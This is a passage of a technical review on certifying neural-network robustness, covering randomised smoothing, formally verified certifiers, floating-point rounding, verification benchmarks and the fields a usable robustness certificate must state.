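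NIST's test suite checks whether raw bits look like fair coin tosses. A good generator should pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs, and all four attacks in the table fall below that on the frequency test, so the test detects them. But each run used a million bits. The weakest attacks became detectable only above about 100,000 bits, far more than the 100 bits NIST recommends as a minimum for this test.

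Length matters because a small bias grows faster than random variation as the number of bits increases. If 49.8% of the bits are ones instead of 50%, the expected shortfall in 100 bits is 0.2, far below the typical random variation of about 5. In a million bits, the expected shortfall is 2,000 and the typical variation is about 500.

The tests also examine the uniform bits, when they should examine the Gaussian noise that software makes from them. A few of the bits affect the shape of the noise much more than the rest. Testing the noise itself is more direct, but the normality test on 5,000 samples missed the last attack in the table at NIST's threshold of 0.01. No test before deployment can detect a generator replaced afterwards, and the NIST suite takes hours to run, which rules out continuous testing.

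Passing such tests is therefore not enough to make a generator trustworthy. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. The operator also has to protect the code that converts the generator's output into noise, and keep the seed secret from anyone who can choose inputs.

### What the live system has to compute

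The certificate describes g, which no system can compute exactly. It does not cover a system that runs the base network once on the unmodified input. A system that takes a vote over noisy copies can still return the wrong class near the edge of the certified ball. In the example with R = 1.145, the certificate guarantees only that, at a distance of 1.1, a noisy copy is classified as A with probability at least Φ(2.29 − 2.2), or 53.6%. If the probability is that low, the other class wins a vote of 100 copies about 21% of the time. With 10,000 copies the chance is negligible. The vote in the deployed system therefore needs its own sample size, failure probability and rule for abstaining.

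Sampling error also makes these certificates harder to refute. Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on randomised smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them and argue that a single lost vote may be due to chance, which becomes more likely as an attacker tries more candidate inputs. A convincing refutation needs a confidence bound at the adversarial input, corrected for the number of candidates tried.

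Rounding in the network causes no difficulty if the operator certifies and deploys the network in the same computing environment. A change of environment is easier to handle than with other methods. If the new environment gives a different class for at most a fraction η of the noisy copies of x, p falls by at most η. With η = 0.001, the radius in the example falls from 1.145 to 1.13. The operator can estimate η by running the same noisy copies in both environments, and does not need to bound the rounding error throughout the ball.

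The noise must also match the threat. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that a certificate covers changes to whatever the noise was added to, whether that is the sound wave or features extracted from it. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) notes that adapting the noise to each input, as some methods do, can invalidate the proof, because both inputs being compared must have the same noise distribution. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) allows σ to vary but requires it to be constant within each certified region.

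### Failure probability over many decisions

The value α limits the chance that the certifier overestimates p for one input. Over N inputs, the expected number of overestimates and the probability of at least one overestimate are both at most N·α. Both limits hold even if the inputs share the same noise.

At α = 0.001, a system that certifies a million decisions a day may overestimate p up to 1,000 times a day. If each decision independently has the full 0.001 chance of an overestimate, the chance of at least one is 63% after 1,000 decisions. After an overestimate, g may still be constant within the computed radius, so the certificate may still be true, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

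The operator can set α to 10^-8 to keep the probability of any overestimate in a million decisions below 1%. This widens the confidence bound relatively little, because the width grows only with the square root of log(1/α).

| α | Largest expected number of overestimates in a million decisions | Radius for 99,000 of 100,000 votes, σ = 0.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.145 | 3.81σ |
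| 10^-8 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 3.56σ |

The operator also has to count repeated attempts. Voráček explains that a certifier that has tested an input once at level α may not draw more samples and test again at the same level, because the first test already uses the full error probability α. He proposes confidence sequences, whose bounds all hold together with probability 1 − α, however long sampling continues. In one version, the certifier updates its bound after 2, 4, 8 and so on samples, and allows the k-th update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the total never exceeds α. His most sample-efficient version needed 531 samples on average to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

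The same series can divide an allowance among an unlimited number of decisions. If the total is 0.01, the millionth decision gets about 10^-14, and the radius in the table falls only to about 1.12.

An attacker can also take an input that should not receive a certificate and resubmit it until the random votes happen to favour it. At α = 0.001 with new noise each time, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is up to 63%. Storing the first answer stops exact repetitions, but the attacker can change one pixel by one level and try again. The number of decisions used to set α therefore has to include every query an attacker could make, not only the expected legitimate traffic.

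## Proving the certifier and the deployed code correct

A sound method can still produce false certificates if its implementation has a bug. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues, and only one of the flaws comes from rounding.

- **Small weights.** The certifier estimates each spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose and rescales it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10^-9 to the length before it divides. If the weights are small, the length can be well below 10^-9. The vector then shrinks at every step, and the estimated norm is too low.
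- **Ties.** The code should compare the winning class with every other class, but it skips any class with the same score as the winner. If all scores are equal, it skips them all and certifies the input at any radius, even though the input lies on the decision boundary.
- **Underflow.** When the weights are close to the smallest normal float32 number, the computed Lipschitz constant is 0, and the certifier accepts every input at every radius.

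An attacker who supplies the network can exploit the first flaw. Halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves the true Lipschitz constants almost unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. The certifier then reported 98.42% verified robust accuracy at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

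A machine-checked proof about the code can rule out such bugs, but only in the parts it covers. Users have to trust the rest, and the line between the proved and the assumed parts is called the trust boundary. To reduce how much users must trust, researchers have proved a certifier's code correct, built certifiers whose answers a small independent program can check, and applied proof tools to the network's own code.

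### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each procedure requires and guarantees. An automatic prover then checks that the code satisfies each guarantee for all inputs that meet the requirements.

The certification procedure receives a vector of scores y, a radius ε and a Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. If it returns "true", the following holds for every network N and every input x:

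if N(x) = y and the constants are valid for N, then N assigns the same class to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The procedure does not need x, because the guarantee applies to any input that produces the scores y. It also correctly rejects ties, where the margin is zero, even at a radius of zero.

Another part of the program computes the Lipschitz constants and guarantees that none is too small. The proof starts with the constant for the last layer alone and works backwards, multiplying by the spectral norm of one more layer at each step. It also covers the Gram iteration and the rounded-up square roots.

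Dafny compiles its real numbers to exact fractions, so the program that runs uses the same arithmetic as the proof. On a two-weight example of the underflow flaw, the certifier returns a constant of 7.3 × 10^-12. This is far larger than the true value of about 2.4 × 10^-38, but it is safe.

The proof relies on three standard facts that Dafny accepts without proof:

- the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality;
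- the Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm;
- the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of that of M.

It also assumes without proof that square roots and spectral norms exist. The mathematics is undisputed, but a mistake in writing down an axiom could let Dafny prove something false. Users also have to trust Dafny's prover and compiler.

The condition N(x) = y is a more serious limitation, because N(x) is the network's output in exact arithmetic. A deployed network supplies rounded scores and may also round differently at x′, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Murray's counterexamples to this certifier rely on this difference between exact and rounded outputs. The proof also covers only dense ReLU networks without biases.

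Requiring a proof rules out few certificates. Verified robust accuracy is 0.01 percentage points lower than the estimate from Leino and colleagues' code on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10. Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds. Computing the Lipschitz constants takes 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network.

### A proved theory with an unproved program

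The check Murray published in 2026 accounts for the network's rounding, but his proof does not cover the check's code. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq and wrote the certifier separately, in about 2,000 lines of Python.

| | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|
| Network that the theorem covers | On exact real numbers | In floating point |
| Code that issues certificates | Proved in Dafny | Tested and audited Python |
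| Mathematics accepted without proof | Three facts about vectors and matrices, and the existence of roots and norms | Ten axioms about the spectral norm, and up to six from Rocq's standard library |
| Assumption about the network's execution | No rounding | Standard IEEE 754 rounding, which Murray tested on his own machine |

Murray used generative AI to develop both the proofs and the Python program. Rocq checks every step of the proofs, so it matters little that AI helped write them, but Rocq does not check the Python program. A reader of the proofs still has to confirm that the axioms, definitions and theorem statements express what Murray intended, and he audited these himself.

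Tests give some evidence that the program is correct. The part that works in real arithmetic exactly reproduces the reference outputs of the Dafny certifier on three image networks, and the complete program rejects all the known counterexamples. But these tests could miss a small error in the rounding allowance. Suppose the program mistakenly subtracted the error bound for the centre of the ball twice, instead of subtracting one bound for the centre and a slightly larger one for the whole ball. This would lower the required margin in the earlier example, about 0.912, by only 0.0002. The program would probably still pass the tests, but Murray's theorem would not cover some of its certificates.

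The Rocq proof doesn't cover the enlarged constants for machines that replace subnormal numbers with zero either, since Murray derived them on paper. Extracting a certifier directly from the Rocq development would remove the gap between theory and code, but he leaves that to future work.

### Certifiers that produce a proof

Proving a certifier correct is impractical if it uses a complicated search. Such a certifier can instead output a proof with each certificate, so that users only have to trust the proof checker.

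For a ReLU network, such a proof can consist of simple arithmetic. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one hidden neuron h = ReLU(x), and a margin of 2 + x − 2.5h. The certifier has to show that the margin is never zero or negative. It considers the two states of the neuron separately:

- If x ≥ 0, then h = x and the margin is 2 − 1.5x. Suppose that 2 − 1.5x ≤ 0. Adding 1.5 times the inequality x ≤ 1 gives 2 ≤ 1.5, which is false.
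- If x ≤ 0, then h = 0 and the margin is 2 + x. Suppose that 2 + x ≤ 0. Adding the inequality −x ≤ 1 gives 2 ≤ 1, which is also false.

The proof consists of the two cases and the multipliers 1.5 and 1. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that no multiplier is negative and that each sum is a contradiction.

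The certifier can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers, because small errors in them usually don't invalidate the proof. With a multiplier of 1.4999 instead of 1.5, the first sum becomes 2 − 0.0001x ≤ 1.4999, which is still false because the left side is at least 1.9999. The checker, however, has to calculate exactly or round safely. If the true sum is 2 ≤ 2, a rounding error could create a false contradiction by changing it to 2 ≤ 1.9999998. An exact checker would have exposed the solver errors behind MIPVerify's false certificates, because no valid proof exists for a false claim.

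Marabou, a certifier for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, can produce proofs based on Farkas' lemma. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written an exact checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs, but exact arithmetic makes it slow.

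Proof size is another obstacle. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a proof of robustness has to cover every combination of neuron states that the input region allows. Each neuron that could be in either state can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons may require about a million cases. Tighter bounds eliminate many of these in practice. But deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so most computer scientists would expect some robust networks to have no short proof of robustness.

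If the inequalities describe the real-number network, even an exact checker proves soundness only in real arithmetic. To cover a deployed network, the certifier could replace each neuron's equation with two inequalities that allow for rounding error. These inequalities would still be linear, so the same kind of proof would work.

### What network files leave out

A proof about the deployed network needs an exact description of its arithmetic. Most certifiers read networks from ONNX files, a common exchange format, but Cordeiro and colleagues argue that these files do not contain enough detail. The documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition, and for some operations it refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch. The format also does not specify the order of additions or the convolution algorithm.

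The conversion to ONNX is also largely manual, with no proof that it preserves the network's behaviour, and there is no standard procedure for showing that a guarantee about the ONNX file also holds for the original program. An ONNX working group has begun to define a version of the format for safety-related systems.

### Treating the network as a C program

A C program specifies number types and individual operations, so general software verification tools can analyse a network written in C without assuming exact arithmetic. For example, they can look for violations of the rule that SoftSign never decreases as its input grows. In float32, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but for the slightly larger input 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994.

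Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 C programs to measure how well these tools work (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). Each program accepts any float32 inputs within a stated range, computes a function, a layer or a whole network, and calls an error function if the result violates a stated property. The tool must decide whether any input can trigger the error.

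The property is true in 450 programs and false in 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right only about half the time. For functions and networks with a single input, the researchers could test every float32 value. In other cases, they built the network to have a known answer or confirmed a counterexample by running the C code. Eight tools each had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

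| Tool | True properties proved, of 450 | Violations found, of 462 | False alarms | Violations missed by a wrong "safe" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CBMC gives the most correct answers, but most of them are counterexamples. Proofs of true properties matter more for certification, and no tool proved more than 17% of the true properties. Wrong "safe" answers are worse than false alarms because they are equivalent to false certificates. All ten wrong "safe" answers came from PeSCo on plain ReLU networks.

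Performance falls quickly as programs grow. On average, the tools solved 42% of the programs that contain a single small layer, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 programs with Lipschitz-bounded networks. When the layers were wider than four neurons, it found violations but proved no true property. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 control problems, whose networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons each.

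Some of the reference answers may be wrong. For 125 control and probability problems, the label "true" comes from certifiers that assume real-number arithmetic, and the researchers acknowledge that it might not hold for the C code. They also checked 208 reported violations from the same source and could not reproduce two of them in C. Another 54 "true" labels rely on a Lipschitz constant of 1, which holds for the real-number network. Rounding could in principle make these labels wrong too, but the bounds probably leave enough room for rounding error.

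Of the programs, 180 call mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose exact results depend on the library. Manino and colleagues repeated these tests with the source code of two libraries included. MUSL's functions have small errors, while CORE-MATH rounds correctly.

| Tool | Definite answers without library code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 169 | 57 | 120 |
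| Pinaka | 127 | 58 | 67 |
| ESBMC | 66 | 54 | 35 |
| PeSCo | 3 | 37 | 7 |
| CPAChecker | 0 | 27 | 4 |

CBMC and Pinaka gave fewer answers with MUSL, but this was mostly an improvement, since nearly all their wrong answers disappeared and they lost almost no correct ones. PeSCo and CPAChecker gave more answers, but most of their answers with MUSL were wrong. ESBMC became slightly worse, probably because it had more code to analyse.

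The benchmark has also exposed errors in the tools. ESBMC versions from around 2022 and 2023 gave many wrong "safe" answers because of a faulty proof algorithm, which its developers discovered only after the release of an earlier benchmark. They reduced its wrong answers from 295 to zero in the 2024 version. It then gave 231 correct and ten wrong answers in 2025, and 114 correct and no wrong answers in 2026. All the benchmark's authors help to develop ESBMC, but they ran it without changes for this study. A tool that analyses floating-point code in detail can therefore still need a proof or an independent check of its answers.

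### Proofs about GPU routines

The C programs suit microcontrollers, but larger networks usually run on GPUs. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, had language models write GPU routines in Nvidia's CUDA language and prove that each matches a PyTorch reference. A translator converts both versions to Lean, a proof assistant. TorchLean supplies the reference's definitions, which work for both real numbers and float32. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that parallel threads do not interfere with each other or access memory outside their arrays.

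The table below shows the results for Claude Opus 5, the more successful of the two models. Each model had up to five valid attempts per routine, and the last column counts routines that passed both checks in the same attempt.

| Operations | Routines | Match proved | Memory and thread safety proved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Matrix products | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
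| Matrix products with further steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Terra matched the reference in 18 cases and passed both checks in 11. None of the 30 routines is a convolution.

The proofs use float32 arithmetic and treat the order of additions as part of the reference. This standard is stricter than that of the six earlier systems Browne and colleagues list, none of which reasons directly about floating-point arithmetic. Lean rejected one version of ReLU that returned negative zero where the reference returns positive zero. A proof over the real numbers could not detect this difference, though it would rarely affect a classifier.

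Lean has no exact model of the GPU's exponential function, so the proofs treat it as an unknown function that is the same in the reference and the routine. They show that the routine applies the exponential to the right values, but they do not bound the exponential's error. The result may not hold if the reference and the routine run on different hardware. When GPT-5.6 Terra replaced the standard exponential with a faster approximation, the proof failed because Lean treated the approximation as a different function.

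Several parts of this system are still unverified. The Lean proof concerns a sequential version of the parallel routine, and nobody has proved the translator correct. In their abstract, Browne and colleagues write that Lean's core checker always checks the floating-point proofs, but they later explain that the system trusts the answers of an external solver. The proofs also concern the CUDA source code rather than the compiled code, so if the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition, the GPU rounds differently from the model in Lean.

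### Reaching networks of practical size

Proving the certifier's code correct is the only one of these approaches that has produced certificates for whole networks with more than a thousand neurons. The largest network that Tobler and colleagues tested has 12 hidden layers and 1,664 hidden neurons. Their proof covers the certifier once for all networks of the permitted type, so it does not become harder as networks grow. Software verification tools have to analyse each network separately, and proof-producing certifiers need a new proof for each region they certify. Bound-propagation tools can handle more than a million neurons, but most of them analyse networks as if they computed with real numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues do not list the leading one, α,β-CROWN, among those that produce proofs.

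A verified certifier for float32 networks of this size looks achievable, because Murray has already proved the theory and his program is short. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. GPU proofs could then help show that the deployed routines perform the arithmetic Murray's theorem assumes, if those routines use ordinary float32 operations.

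The restriction to dense networks will probably be harder to remove than the unproved Python code. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, Tobler and colleagues' certifier reaches a verified robust accuracy of 35.95%. The best result they cite at that radius is 78.1%, which used a more advanced network design and an unverified certifier.

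## What a certificate must state

A correct proof protects a system only against the attackers its theorem covers. The user of a certificate therefore needs to know which of these three attackers it is meant to withstand.

| Attacker | What this attacker can do | What the certificate must cover | Work that demonstrates the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls inputs only | Searches for an input that refutes the certificate | Every input the system accepts within the true radius, with safe rounding in the certifier and in the measurement of distance | Jin and colleagues |
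| Also supplied or altered the weights | Chooses weights that enlarge rounding errors or hide a backdoor | Rounding and overflow in the network with exactly these weights, whatever is normal for other networks | Murray; Zombori and colleagues |
| Knows or influences the computing environment | Looks for inputs that fail in one environment, or causes the environment to change | Every result the network could compute in any environment where it may run | Szász and colleagues |

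One attacker can fit several rows. To exploit the networks that Szász and colleagues built to misbehave only in certain environments, an attacker would need to supply the weights and know where they will run. An attacker can sometimes influence the environment without access to the machine. If a server batches requests, anyone who sends many at once can change the batch size and possibly the order of additions. This last risk is inferred from how batching works, not from a published attack.

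### The fields

The table lists what a usable certificate must contain. Requirements marked "Inferred" follow from published results, but none of the works named states them as requirements. The list as a whole is also inferred.

| Field | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input and decision | The certified input or its hash, and the class | Inferred |
| Input domain | The permitted values, such as 8-bit pixels or all float32 numbers | Murray; Cordeiro and colleagues |
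| Preprocessing | Every step between the system's input and the network's | Cordeiro and colleagues for the problem; details inferred |
| Distance | Norm, exact radius, units, and a measurement that never underestimates | Jin and colleagues for the measurement; the rest inferred |
| Weights | A hash of the architecture and of the weights in their deployed form | Inferred |
| Computing environment | Number format, rounding, subnormals, accumulation order, libraries, hardware and batch size | Murray; Szász and colleagues |
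| Ties | The values the program compares, and the class it returns if they are equal | Inferred |
| Subject of the claim | The real-number network or the deployed one | Szász and colleagues |
| Error bounds | The allowance for rounding, and the conditions that rule out overflow | Murray |
| Failure probability | Its size, and whether it applies to each input or to an average | Cohen and colleagues for each input; the rest inferred |
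| Certifier | Version, settings and trust boundary | Murray for the trust boundary; the rest inferred |
| Voiding changes | Changes after which the certificate no longer holds | Inferred |

### Inputs and distance

Cordeiro and colleagues give a robustness property for digit images in two specification languages, CAISAR and Vehicle. Both versions require every altered pixel to stay between 0 and 1, but the CAISAR version uses float64 numbers and the Vehicle version uses exact fractions. A certificate for a set of inputs also covers any subset of it, but not necessarily a larger set. If a certifier has checked only 8-bit images, its certificate does not cover a system that also accepts float32 arrays from other programs.

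The network rarely receives the object that the attacker changes. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the things a system handles, such as photographs, and the vectors its network receives the "embedding gap". For example, the radius of 0.1 in Murray's certificates for the HIGGS networks applies after a program has rescaled each of the 28 measurements to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a measurement originally had a standard deviation of 50, the certificate allows it to change by up to 5 in its original units. A reader therefore needs to know the original standard deviation to interpret the radius.

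Two programs can also carry out the same preprocessing step differently. To scale 8-bit pixels to the range from 0 to 1, one program might divide by 255 and another might multiply by a stored value of 1/255. In float32, a pixel value of 3 becomes about 0.01176470611 in the first program and 0.01176470704 in the second. For a whole MNIST image, the two results are less than 10^-5 apart in Euclidean distance. An operator can subtract this distance from the radius, but only if the certificate names the method the certifier used.

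A certificate must state the radius's units, because a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. It must also state the radius's exact value, because float32 stores 0.3, like the earlier radius of 1.1, as a slightly larger number.

### The network and its environment

VNN-LIB, the usual language for stating properties of neural networks, describes the permitted inputs and the required outputs but does not identify the network. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a separate ONNX file supplies it. The same property file therefore works with any network that has the right number of inputs and outputs, and only the operator's records connect a result to particular weights. Including a hash of the network in the certificate makes it possible to check this connection.

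A certificate can state its environment as a range, such as any order of additions, or as a single configuration, such as one GPU product with one library version and batch size. A wider range usually requires a larger deduction for rounding, but fewer updates void the certificate.

The field for ties must specify which values the program compares. Murray's theorem guarantees that the winning score is strictly larger than every other score throughout the ball, so no tie can occur as long as the program compares the scores themselves. Many programs first convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which applies the exponential to each score and divides by the total. If one score is 0.1 and another is the next larger float32 number, their exponentials differ by less than float32 can represent near 1, so both classes get the same probability. The program then applies its rule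 for ties and may return the class with the lower score. An operator can avoid this by choosing the class before the conversion.

### The strength of the claim

A certificate for the real-number network may still be useful, for example to compare training methods, but it is not a claim about the deployed network. A certificate for the deployed network should state the computed margin, the deduction for the radius and the deduction for rounding separately. In the earlier example, the margin is 0.95 and the deductions are 0.9 for the radius and 0.012 for rounding, which leaves 0.038. A reader can then see that a change of environment that adds 0.05 to the rounding error would use up the remainder.

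A certificate's failure probability can apply to each input, as the limit α does in standard randomised smoothing, or only on average across inputs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a test that takes little compute, and guarantee only the average. They adjust the test on a set of ordinary, unlabelled inputs so that the expected share of future inputs it approves despite a changed decision is at most α.

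On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the faster test certified 56.11% of images with 51 network runs per image. Full smoothing certified 70.06% with 2,000 runs per image. Here α was 0.05, so the guarantee allows up to 5 wrong approvals per 100 attacked inputs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the limit is not guaranteed for any particular input or class. If 4% of a system's images show stop signs, an attacker could succeed on all of them while the average stays below 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs resemble those used to adjust the test, and this assumption fails if the attacker starts from unusually vulnerable images. A certificate must therefore state when its guarantee is an average, and such a certificate is poorly suited to a system in which an attacker can choose the target.

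### The certifier and changes that void the certificate

Murray's account of what his proof covers is a good model for stating a trust boundary. A certificate should also state the settings used to compute it. Murray used 12 rounds of Gram iteration for his main results but 20 when testing the MNIST network against known counterexamples, because he wanted the tightest bounds there. Both settings are sound, but an input close to the limit could pass with 20 rounds and fail with 12, so an auditor who does not know the setting might be unable to reproduce the certificate.

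Most changes that void a certificate are changes to something recorded in its other fields, such as retraining, conversion to a coarser number format or a new method of scaling pixels. Any such change voids the certificate unless the field gives a range that includes the new value. A certificate also becomes void, even if the system hasn't changed, when someone finds a bug in the certifier or an input that refutes the certificate. For randomised smoothing, the operator also has to stop relying on the stated overall probability of failure once the system has made more decisions than the calculation allowed for.

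### Test-set results and live certificates

Published results usually describe a test set. With the float32 check, the MNIST model has a verified robust accuracy of 95.17% on 10,000 known images. On new images of the same kind, it would probably be within half a percentage point of that, but the figure does not certify any new image. Cordeiro and colleagues note that specifications normally cover small regions around known inputs, and a new image will almost never lie in one of them.

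A live system has to certify the input it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which the system uses the decision if the certificate succeeds and abstains if it fails. Suppose the attacker moved a clean input x by at most ε to x′. If the system certifies x′ at radius ε, then x lies inside the certified ball, so the network gives both inputs the same class and the attack has not changed the decision. The system can establish this without access to x.

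This argument works only if the distance is the same in both directions, which is not true for some attacks. If an attacker can delete words from a message, the original may be longer than the received text, so the certificate must cover every text that the system could get by inserting words into what it received. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the term "inverse ball" for the region that the defender has to check.

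An attacker who cannot change the system's classification may still be able to make it abstain. In the earlier example, the radius deduction L·ε is 0.9 and an input needs a margin above 0.912. An image with a margin of 1.5 passes, but an attacker who moves it 0.3 towards the decision boundary might lower its margin to 0.6. The class would stay the same, but the system would abstain. For every attacked version to be sure of passing, the original needs a margin of about 1.82, roughly twice the usual requirement. A test-set result at radius ε therefore overstates how often a live system would keep issuing certificates under attack. For a certifier with a single Lipschitz constant, a result at 2ε is the better guide. This is an inference from the form of the check.

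Abstentions are common even without an attack. The float32 check fails for 4.5% of the MNIST test images and 81.1% of the CIFAR-10 images. The operator has to decide in advance how the system handles such inputs. It might refuse the request, pass it to a person, or run a slower certifier that accepts more inputs. The right choice depends on the application, since refusing to open a door is usually safe but refusing to brake is not. Zargarbashi and colleagues test the slower option by using full smoothing whenever their faster test fails, which certified 72.35% of the ImageNet images with 829 runs on average. Returning the uncertified decision as if it were certified would defeat the purpose, because an attacker could aim for inputs that fail certification.

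### Certified decisions that are wrong

A certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same throughout a ball around an input, but that class can be wrong. Subtracting verified robust accuracy from the share of test inputs that Murray's check certifies gives the share that is certified but misclassified.

| Model | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong | Wrong decisions among certified ones |
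|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.50% | 95.17% | 0.33% | 0.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 82.16% | 78.47% | 3.69% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.90% | 16.96% | 1.94% | 10.3% |
| HIGGS-1024 | 76.76% | 59.13% | 17.63% | 23.0% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 85.01% | 74.54% | 10.47% | 12.3% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 74.06% | 68.33% | 5.73% | 7.7% |

On HIGGS-1024, nearly a quarter of the certified decisions on ordinary test inputs, with no attack, are wrong, even though every one of the certificates may be true.

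Attackers can produce such certificates on purpose. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced "spoofed" certificates by altering an image in ways that are large in total but hard to see, so that it receives the wrong class and a large certified radius. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, limited the changes to the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. Their altered ImageNet photographs look more natural, and some have a larger certified radius than the original. Both papers stress that the certificates remain valid, because the altered image lies outside the original's certified ball.

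Such a change has a minimum size. If the original image has a true certificate with radius R₁ and the altered image has one with radius R₂ for a different class, the two certified balls cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by more than R₁ + R₂. To spoof a certificate of radius 0.3 for an image that already had one of the same radius, the attacker has to move it by more than 0.6. A live certificate therefore still protects against an attacker who can move inputs by at most 0.3, but not against one who can move them further.

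A certificate also cannot show whether someone has tampered with its input. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, points out that clean and attacked inputs both receive certificates. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) observes that an attacked input on the decision boundary would have a radius of zero and probably prompt an inspection. An input with a spoofed certificate raises no such suspicion, and an operator who treats a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy input would trust it more than many clean images.

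According to *Position*, attackers can use certified radii to guide their search. An operator could therefore reasonably record the radius internally rather than return it to the user. Withholding it makes the search harder, but the certificate must still hold against an attacker who knows the network and can calculate the radius independently.

### Changes outside the ball

A radius of 0.3 is small for an MNIST image. It allows an attacker to change one pixel by 76 of the 255 intensity levels, or all 784 pixels by two levels each. Many changes that a person would consider minor exceed this radius.

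| Change to an MNIST image | Euclidean length | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| One black pixel becomes white | 1 | 3.3 |
| Every pixel becomes 0.05 brighter | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1, up or down | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| A white stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways | 6.3 | 21 |

The third row shows why the norm matters. Researchers often test MNIST classifiers against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a Euclidean certificate with radius 0.3 does not cover all such changes. The other rows matter more in practice, because someone holding an object in front of a camera can move it or change the lighting and has no reason to keep the Euclidean length of the change to the image small.

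*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for such balls (ℓp is a family of norms that includes Euclidean length and the largest change to any pixel). It argues that a model needs at least this kind of robustness to be used safely in security-critical domains, and that certification ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks. This supports requiring a certificate, since a classifier that fails under changes this small can hardly be safe against larger ones. It does not show that a certificate is sufficient, so the operator should compare the radius with the changes an attacker could make in the actual setting, as in the table, and use other protections against those outside the ball.

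### A specimen certificate

The MNIST model in Murray's paper is probably as well documented as any network with a certificate for float32 execution. The table fills in the fields for one of its 9,550 certified test images at ε = 0.3. "Published" means the paper supports the entry, and "blank" means an operator would have to supply it.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Input and decision | Hash of the image; predicted class | Blank |
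| Input domain | All vectors of 784 finite float32 numbers, which includes every 8-bit image after scaling | Published |
| Preprocessing | Pixels scaled from 0–255 to 0–1 | Published |
| | Exact method of scaling and rounding | Blank |
| Distance | Euclidean, at most 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, between the vectors that the network receives | Published |
| Weights | Eight hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, ten outputs, no biases | Published |
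| | Hash of the roughly 216,000 weights | Blank |
| Computing environment | Float32, rounding to nearest with ties to even, subnormals kept, separate additions and multiplications in any order | Published; the machine-checked proof covers left-to-right sums only |
| | Single-threaded NumPy (a Python library for numerical work) on an Apple M4 processor | Published |
| | NumPy version | Blank |
| Ties | None possible, if the program compares the scores directly | Published |
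| Subject of the claim | The deployed network | Published |
| Error bounds | Formulas for both rounding deductions; overflow checks passed | Published |
| | Computed margins and deductions for this image | Blank |
| Failure probability | Zero, if the assumptions hold and the program is correct | Inferred from the theorem |
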